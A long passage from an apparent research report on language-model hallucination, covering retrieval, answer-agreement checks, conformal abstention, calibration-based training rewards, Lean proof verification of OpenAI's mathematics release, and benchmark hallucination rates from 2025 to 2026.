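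Developers have combined language models with retrieval since about 2020. A program turns the user's question into a search, finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on them. A retrieved fact doesn't have to be stored in the model's parameters, so, as Guo and Li note, the memory limit they proved does not apply to it. Retrieval can also supply facts that appeared only once in the training data, or never.

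*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, as percentages of all questions. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieval | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
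| Llama-3.1-8B, no retrieval | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieval | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |

Retrieval helped Qwen a great deal. With retrieval, Llama gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones, because it abstained less often. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, Llama's error rate rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. A likely reason is that documents on the right topic make a model more likely to answer, even when they don't contain the answer. Both models date from 2024, and larger ones may use documents much better.

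A model that answers from search results can go wrong at several points. Suppose the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, the passage is true 98% of the time, and the model reports it correctly 97% of the time. All three go right for about 90% of questions, so a model that always answers could be wrong on nearly 10%. Misreporting is the easiest of these failures to catch, since a program can compare the answer with the passage. A model can also abstain when the search finds nothing useful. But neither check catches a false passage that the model reports faithfully, and search can't supply facts that nobody has published, such as some people's birthdays.

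### Asking more than once

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. They should agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so it would have failed this test.

Different wordings of the same answer make agreement hard to measure. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same. Suppose you ask where a scientist was born and get these five answers: "Paris", "In Paris", "She was born in Paris", "It was Paris" and "Lyon". A program that compares wording finds five different answers. A language model that checks whether each answer implies the others finds two groups, one with four answers and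 one with a single answer. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is then

−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Five answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0 bits, and five answers naming different cities would have 2.32 bits. With a cut-off of 0.8 bits, the system answers only if at least four of the five samples agree.

Checking whether repeated answers agree works best when guesses are spread over many possibilities. If a model picks birthdays at random, the chance that at least four of its five guesses agree is about one in ten million. If it guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, the chance is 37.5%. The method also does badly when a model favours one wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong date 70% of the time, that date passes the test in 53% of cases, and at 95% it nearly always passes. Models can learn such errors from a mistake repeated on many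 websites or from a fact that has since changed. More samples don't help with these errors, because they only give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer.

Kalai and colleagues' two-sample check on SimpleQA showed both the benefit of agreement and this weakness. Wei and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on training. When they took the majority answer from several samples of Llama-3.1-8B, using more samples reduced errors and increased both correct answers and abstentions. After they trained the model for accuracy alone, it almost never abstained, and extra samples reduced errors much less.

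The lower bounds for calibrated models do not apply to a system that withholds its guesses, and the result by Karbasi and colleagues on detecting hallucinations does not apply to a system that judges a single answer at a time. The main drawback is the extra computation, since five samples take about five times as much as one.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Agreement gives each answer a score, but someone must still decide how high the score has to be for the system to give the answer. Conformal abstention, which adapts a statistical method called conformal prediction, sets this threshold in a way that guarantees a maximum error rate. It requires a set of questions with known answers, drawn from the same mix as the questions the system will receive in use.

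The developer runs the model on these questions and records the score of each answer and whether it was right. The threshold starts so high that the system answers nothing. The developer then lowers it as far as possible while

(number of wrong answers above the threshold + 1) ÷ (number of labelled questions + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 999 labelled questions and an α of 5%, the system may give up to 49 wrong answers. The expected error rate on the next question is then at most 5%.

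The guarantee holds because the 999 labelled questions and the new one come from the same source, so the new one is no more likely than any other to be among those answered wrongly. If at most 50 of the 1,000 have wrong answers above the threshold, the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 5%. The rule adds 1 to the count of wrong answers in case the model gets the new question wrong.

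This argument holds regardless of how the model works or how good its scores are. The guarantee is compatible with the diagonal proofs because it concerns an average over a particular mix of questions and lets the system abstain as often as necessary, whereas the proofs concern the worst possible questions and treat "I don't know" as an error.

With a poor score, the system can answer fewer questions. Suppose the model would get 600 of the 999 questions right if it answered them all. If every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, the system could answer 649 questions, 49 of them wrongly. If the scores were random, it would reach 49 wrong answers after answering about 120 questions. Both systems meet the 5% limit, but about 40% of the second system's answers would be wrong. Someone who relies on individual answers needs a limit on the share of given answers that are wrong. That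 requires a more complicated rule, because raising the threshold can increase this share as well as reduce it.

The guarantee also fails when the questions change. Suppose 90% of the labelled questions are about familiar subjects, where the system errs 1% of the time, and 10% are about obscure ones, where it errs 41% of the time. The overall error rate is 5%. If half of users' questions are later about obscure subjects, the overall rate rises to 21%, even with the same model and threshold. Bowen Xu's open-world argument applies, since no set of labelled questions can represent every future use. Developers can label new questions regularly, but they will always be adjusting to questions that users have already asked.

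Guaranteeing a very low error rate requires a lot of labelled data. Because of the added 1, the smallest rate this rule can guarantee with n labelled questions is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million requires 999,999 questions. A system can still be more accurate than a developer can certify by this method.

### Rewarding honest uncertainty

All these checks work better if the model's own confidence is informative. The usual training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as binary tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it also depends on how well the model judges its own answer. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

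c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a measure that meteorologists have used for forecasts since 1950. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the average reward for reporting it honestly is p², which is always higher for a likelier answer. Not every way of scoring confidence has this property. If log-loss replaced the squared term in the reward, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score exactly 0.

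In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that imitate an incomplete search. Each question came with eight paragraphs, including both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. They compared the new reward with the ordinary one on questions of this type and on six unfamiliar datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

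| Reward | Accuracy, same type | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration errors almost exactly equal the shares of wrong answers (37.0% and 46.1%), as expected from a model that reports full confidence in every answer, even when the paragraphs it needs are missing. The new reward largely corrected this on questions like those in training, with little loss of accuracy, but it removed only about half of the calibration error on unfamiliar questions.

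Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The retrained model reached 0.09 even when they told it to skip that reasoning.

In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their method generates several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These scores favour an abstention over a wrong answer, and a right answer over an abstention. When abstentions also earn −1, the model learns nothing from a wrong answer paired with an abstention, because both get the same score.

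They trained the same models with both sets of scores, which is the kind of comparison that Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading lacked. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval, averaged over the four sets of questions (the last two columns are arithmetic):

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
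| Abstention earns −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

Changing the score for abstention cut the error rate by about 29 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 8 points. This is strong evidence that incentives in training can cause or prevent hallucination, at least in small models. It does not show how far benchmark scores influence the developers of commercial models.

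The *TruthRL* reward also did better than training the model to abstain on hard questions. In an older method, R-Tuning, developers train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never gets right, which Wei and colleagues identified by sampling 256 responses to each question. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had an error rate of 11.3% and answered 9.8% of questions correctly. With the *TruthRL* reward, its error rate was slightly higher, at 12.9%, but it answered 18.6% of questions correctly.

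Even so, 30% of the answers the trained Llama model gave were wrong. It answered 15.9% of all MuSiQue questions incorrectly and 15.0% correctly, so it would have scored higher there by always abstaining. One reason may be that, with a one-point penalty, a guess still raises the expected score whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

Both rewards escape the bounds for base models, because they train the model to do something other than reproduce its training text.

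### Signals inside the model

A model's activations, the values it computes while processing text, may contain information about its reliability that is missing from its answers. Damani and colleagues describe several earlier attempts to use this information. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to judge from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In 2025, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found signs of errors in the activations that were not apparent in the output.

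Damani and colleagues also compared several such signals. The table shows how often each one scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal would do this 50% of the time.

| Signal | Same type as training | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the ordinary model | 50% | 50% |
| Simple classifier on the ordinary model's activations | 55% | 53% |
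| Second language model trained to judge the answers | 66% | 58% |
| Probability the ordinary model gave to the words of its answer | 72% | 60% |
| Confidence stated by the retrained model | 69% | 68% |

The ordinary model's stated confidence was useless, but on familiar questions the probabilities it assigned to its own words distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other signal. The model therefore had usable information that it did not state, which is further evidence against the strong form of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim.

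But none of these signals is close to reliable. Even the retrained model assigned higher confidence to the wrong answer in nearly a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It still achieved a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions, because calibration requires confidence to match accuracy on average, not to separate every right answer from every wrong one. Damani and colleagues add that the model can still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

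If the errors come from limited memory, better use of internal signals will eventually stop reducing them, because the trade-off that Guo and Li proved applies to these signals too. Reducing them further would require more memory or an outside source.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can check a proof without relying on any model's confidence. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. A model can therefore generate any number of attempts, and a developer can discard those that Lean rejects.

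Formal proof checking avoids the difficulty that Sikka and Sikka raised about tasks where checking is as hard as doing, because a computer can check a fully written proof quickly even if finding it was very hard. The checker is also the kind of outside help that Xu and colleagues exempt from their theorem. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof from the axioms, but a system that never finds a proof can abstain.

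On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has translated many of the proofs into Lean and will add more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

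OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error, a day after releasing 722. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three belonged to a group without Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

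Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an error rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the serious errors someone noticed within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean verification.

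OpenAI also gave the model about 4,000 problems but published results for 372, or about 9%. According to thezvi, the prompt told the model to solve each problem in full even if it was an open one, which would discourage abstention. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model admitted failure and how often it wrote a false proof that was later filtered out.

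### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a model translated "two primes" into Lean as "two whole numbers", Lean would accept a trivial proof that left the conjecture unproved. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

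People can often check this themselves, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. One of the most important results in the release, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, takes 199 pages, but its formal statement is nine lines long. Leech and colleagues see little room for error in that statement because it uses a standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library.

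The written explanation may be wrong even if the theorem is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to turn the argument into a Lean proof. The statement is true, but the faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT's Lean proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

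Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code that OpenAI published for a proof it announced in September 2026. The proof concerns whether solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always remain well behaved. In one place, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

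They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the main theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof does not verify every claim in the paper. A false intermediate claim in the paper would still be a hallucination, since the paper presents it as true.

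Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general even harder than the halting problem. Like the earlier results from computability theory, this result concerns all possible texts and gives no error rate for the ones mathematicians actually write. A model could also flag an ambiguous sentence for clarification instead of resolving it.

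Formal checking can also be used in other areas with exact rules, such as checking that a program meets its specification. It offers little help with arbitrary facts. No axiom implies that Ada was born on 3 May, so someone would have to enter her birthday as an assumption, and Lean would accept a false date just as it would accept the true one.

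## What measured hallucination rates show (2025 to 2026)

Few of the questions people ask chatbots can be checked by a proof checker, so developers track factual errors with test questions. Newer models don't always do better on these tests. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both hallucinated more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The first two columns below come from the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that the model abstained whenever it was neither right nor wrong.

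| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge. It said that o3 gets more right and more wrong than o1 because it makes more claims, but added that the cause needs more research. The share of questions answered was 29 percentage points higher for o3 than for o1, with right answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. If o3's other answers matched o1's, most of the additional answers were wrong. With a penalty of one point per error, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26. OpenAI did not say whether the models could search the web.

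Four months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and that 44% fewer of its responses contained a major factual error (Creative Collaboration, *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less*, 2025). The 9.6% and 12.9% rates count claims instead of questions, so they leave out abstentions, which make no claim, and can't be compared with the PersonQA rates.

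Aigazine gives second-hand figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. OpenAI tested the model on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access graded the responses.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

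GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor on both measures, so the improvement wasn't steady even within one company's series.

### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that many tests have become too easy to be useful for tracking progress. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate can be as low as about 1% without web search. With search, GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly.

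Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions in fields where mistakes can have serious consequences: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and scientific research, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on scientific research came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each of the first two answers, another language model generated the user's follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns.

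The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging system based on GPT-5-mini then searched the web, opened the full text where it could, and checked whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination, even if the source supported part of it. Abstentions did not count as hallucinations. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged five claims per answer from 100 conversations in each field, or at most 1,500 claims per field. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so they judged all 600 of those answers as wholes and flagged any that installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

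Under this standard, a true claim can count as a hallucination. This happens, for example, when a model gives the right survival rate for a disease but cites a paper that doesn't contain it. The model is wrong about the paper, but a reader who only wanted the survival rate would not be misled.

The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 research claims, it agreed with human annotators about content 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

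The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
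| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by more than a quarter, but with search Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse in law. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts these results with a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that language models no longer hallucinate.

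### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. Search cut Opus 4.5's rate of invented or wrongly described references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but its rate of unsupported content only from 83.9% to 29.5%. These categories overlap, because a claim with an invented reference usually fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source but go beyond it:

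| Model, research questions | Bad reference | Real reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking cited real papers instead of invented ones, but about half of its claims that cited real papers still lacked support, down from two thirds without search. For Opus 4.5, search reduced that share from about three quarters to one quarter.

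Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference between references and content comes from how often each appears online. Many pages repeat a paper's title, but its details usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited more research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

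Models often give bad references when they answer without search. This fits Kalai and Vempala's view that calibration isn't the main cause of invented references, since even a paper with five citations appears in several places online.

### Size, reasoning and earlier mistakes

Larger models hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. Greater capacity to store facts could explain this, but the test can't separate the effect of capacity from that of other differences between the models.

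Reasoning lowered hallucination rates for some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. One possible reason more reasoning doesn't always help is that models that reason longer also write more detailed answers, which gives them more chances to be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different legal sources without reasoning and 920 at the highest setting.

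In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, much as GPT-4 did in Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiment. But on the research questions, only 4% to 20% of the bad references in first answers reappeared later, depending on the model, so repeated references alone probably don't explain the rise. The follow-up questions may have been harder. In programming, the rate fell with each turn, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conversations narrowing from a broad request to fixing a particular function.

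Fan and colleagues also ran a separate test of 350 short questions, some about obscure real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a few traces in the training data are enough to prompt a guess but not to supply the answer. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without, especially on the obscure real items.

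### A test that penalises wrong answers

Most of the newest comparable figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis runs on models without web search. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Claude's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models to higher accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The highest accuracy also rose, from 57% for GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results to 67%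 for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from *AA-Omniscience* that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The v1.1 results of 1 November are therefore not directly comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The published figures make it possible to work out how two of these models divided their answers, if partly correct answers score nothing:

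| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test, but its error rate was more than four times Carbon's. To match Carbon's reliability, Fable 5.1 would have to identify and withhold most of its wrong answers.

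Artificial Analysis measures hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it was not among the three highest scorers, so it scored at most 46 and answered at most about half of the questions correctly. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model with only about a billion parameters can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have abstained on nearly all of them.

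The improvement seems unlikely to come from test questions entering the models' training data. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

### Why rates range from 1% to over 50%

Subject matter explains some of the spread in hallucination rates. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, on which the GPT-5 models can get about 1% of claims wrong without search. HalluHard's questions require details that may appear in only one document, and GPT-5.2 Thinking without search failed on more than half of the claims or answers.

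Hallucination rates also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 0.8% per claim but 5.8% per response, even though the second figure includes only major errors. If each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 8% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with 100 claims has a 55% chance. A developer could therefore report either 0.8% or 55% for the same long answers. This calculation is LeCun's formula with claims in place of tokens.

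Abstentions can also make a hallucination rate look better or worse. On *ECLeKTic*, a test of factual knowledge in several languages, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the model. It can have answered at most 32.7% of the questions correctly, so at least 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

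Some tests use questions that models have already failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counted how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

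Testing models on selected failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions, independently of each other. On the questions the first model got wrong, its error rate is 100% and the second's is 10%, although neither is better overall. If some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison would favour Astra in the same way.

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against artificial worlds. It includes a hard subset of 12 settings, chosen because at least five models hallucinated at least 20% of the time in them, so high rates are expected. The lowest average rate was 15.5%, for o3, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Although o3 had done worse than o1 on PersonQA, it hallucinated less here than models released about a year later. A drop in hallucination on one test therefore does not necessarily carry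 over to another.

### Falls and remainders

Models have improved considerably on some fixed tests. On HalluHard, without reasoning or search, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 71.8%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the best score rose from 4.8 to 44 in ten months. But no model in these results answered most of the questions on a general test without making an error.

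A falling hallucination rate doesn't rule out a floor. If successive models err on 40%, 20% and 12% of questions, later models might approach zero or level off at 10%, and three data points are too few to tell which. The rate may also fall only because models abstain more often, which wouldn't show how low it can go when models answer the same share of questions.

The remaining errors don't establish a floor either. Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers could concern facts that were missing from its training data or that it failed to store. They could also be guesses that it would have withheld if trained with a different reward, or correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. Retrieval, which AA-Omniscience does not allow, could supply many of the missing facts.

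The choice of questions can also keep measured error rates from falling to zero. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models answered correctly, which left a harder set. A company that did this every year could keep reporting substantial error rates, even if models made steadily fewer mistakes on the questions people actually ask.

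## What evidence would show whether a floor exists

A floor would also apply to models nobody has built, so no measured hallucination rate can establish one directly. But experiments can show whether errors rise and fall as each argument predicts.

### What each argument predicts

Most of the arguments for a floor are theorems. Experiments can't refute a theorem, but they can show that real models don't meet its conditions or that most of the models' errors have another cause.

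| Argument | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical: a calibrated base model must guess at arbitrary facts it hasn't seen | Base models' error rates follow the monofact rate, however large the models are | Base models stay calibrated but err much less often than the monofact rate implies |
| Memory: a model with too little room confuses facts with falsehoods | Errors on often-repeated facts rise with the number of facts, and fall with a larger model or retrieval | Longer training of the same model removes the errors |
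| Computation: some questions need more steps than a model can take | Errors rise with the number of steps needed, even when errors cost more than abstentions | Models abstain when they run out of steps, or longer working removes the errors |
| Breadth: covering all the truth means risking falsehoods | Models trained only on true examples state more falsehoods whenever they cover more unseen truths | Such a model covers more unseen truths without stating more falsehoods |

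A test of the statistical argument has to use base models, because frequent abstention makes a chatbot miscalibrated. The breadth theorems describe behavior in the limit, so a finite experiment can test them only indirectly. A more direct test would add false examples, labelled as false, to the training data. This should reduce the conflict between breadth and accuracy if Kalavasis and colleagues are right about its cause.

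No experiment can test the computability theorem, because it guarantees errors only somewhere among infinitely many questions. A model could answer a billion questions correctly and still fail on others. Getting them all wrong wouldn't confirm the theorem either, because a lookup table could answer any finite set of questions correctly.

### Error rate against coverage

The other arguments depend on how much a model answers, so a single error rate is not enough to test them. A developer can rank a model's answers by confidence, withhold the least confident ones first, and plot the error rate against coverage, the share of questions the model answers. This error-coverage curve always starts at zero, because a model that answers nothing makes no errors.

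If a model knows 70% of the answers and can tell which ones, its error curve stays at zero until it has answered 70% of the questions. After that, every added answer is wrong, apart from lucky guesses. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, the curve is a straight line from zero to its error rate when it answers every question.

The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues gives a second point on this kind of curve for four models, because it lowered coverage as well as errors. Gemini 3 Pro's coverage, for example, fell from 99% to 70%. The last two columns below give estimates of each model's error rate at the same reduced coverage if it had withheld answers at random, or withheld its wrong answers first. All figures are calculated from rounded scores.

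| Model, with the check | Coverage | Error rate | Withholding at random | Withholding wrong answers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 14% | 26% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 51% | 15% | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 20% | 24% | 17% |

Gemini 3 Pro originally answered 71% of the questions correctly, so it could have avoided all its errors at 70% coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 37% correctly, so at 54% coverage its error rate would have been 17% even with a perfect choice of which answers to withhold. Reducing that rate further would require more correct answers or lower coverage.

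Learning more facts therefore extends the coverage a model could reach without error, and recognising errors better brings the model closer to that limit. If Guo and Li are right about memory, recognition also has a limit for arbitrary facts. When a model is exactly as confident in some falsehoods as in the facts, the curve rises from the first answer.

The decisive question is whether the error rate goes to zero as models improve, while they still answer a useful share of questions that nobody chose in advance. Requiring them to answer a useful share rules out programs that merely abstain. Using questions that nobody chose in advance rules out databases built to answer them and tests made up of earlier models' failures. The fairest sample would come from questions that people ask after the model is finished, with the required share fixed before anyone sees the results.

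### Why trend lines can't yet answer it

Suppose developers test a series of models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the last. The error rate could have a floor of 1%, with each step halving the part above it, or it could have no floor, with each step cutting the whole rate by about 42%.

| Tenfold increases in computation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with a 1% floor | 10% | 5.5% | 3.25% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
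| Error rate with no floor | 10% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

After three steps, the error rates in the two worlds differ by about 0.1 percentage points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.45 points at that error rate, so chance alone would often produce a larger difference. Detecting the gap reliably would take more than 100,000 questions, even if the researchers knew the exact shape of both curves. In practice they wouldn't know the shapes, and a slightly slower decline with no floor would fit the first series about as well. The curves separate clearly after six steps, but the last model would need a thousand times as much computation as the fourth.

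Published trends have the same weakness. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored their accuracy. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results for 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters and the number of scholarly works on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation.

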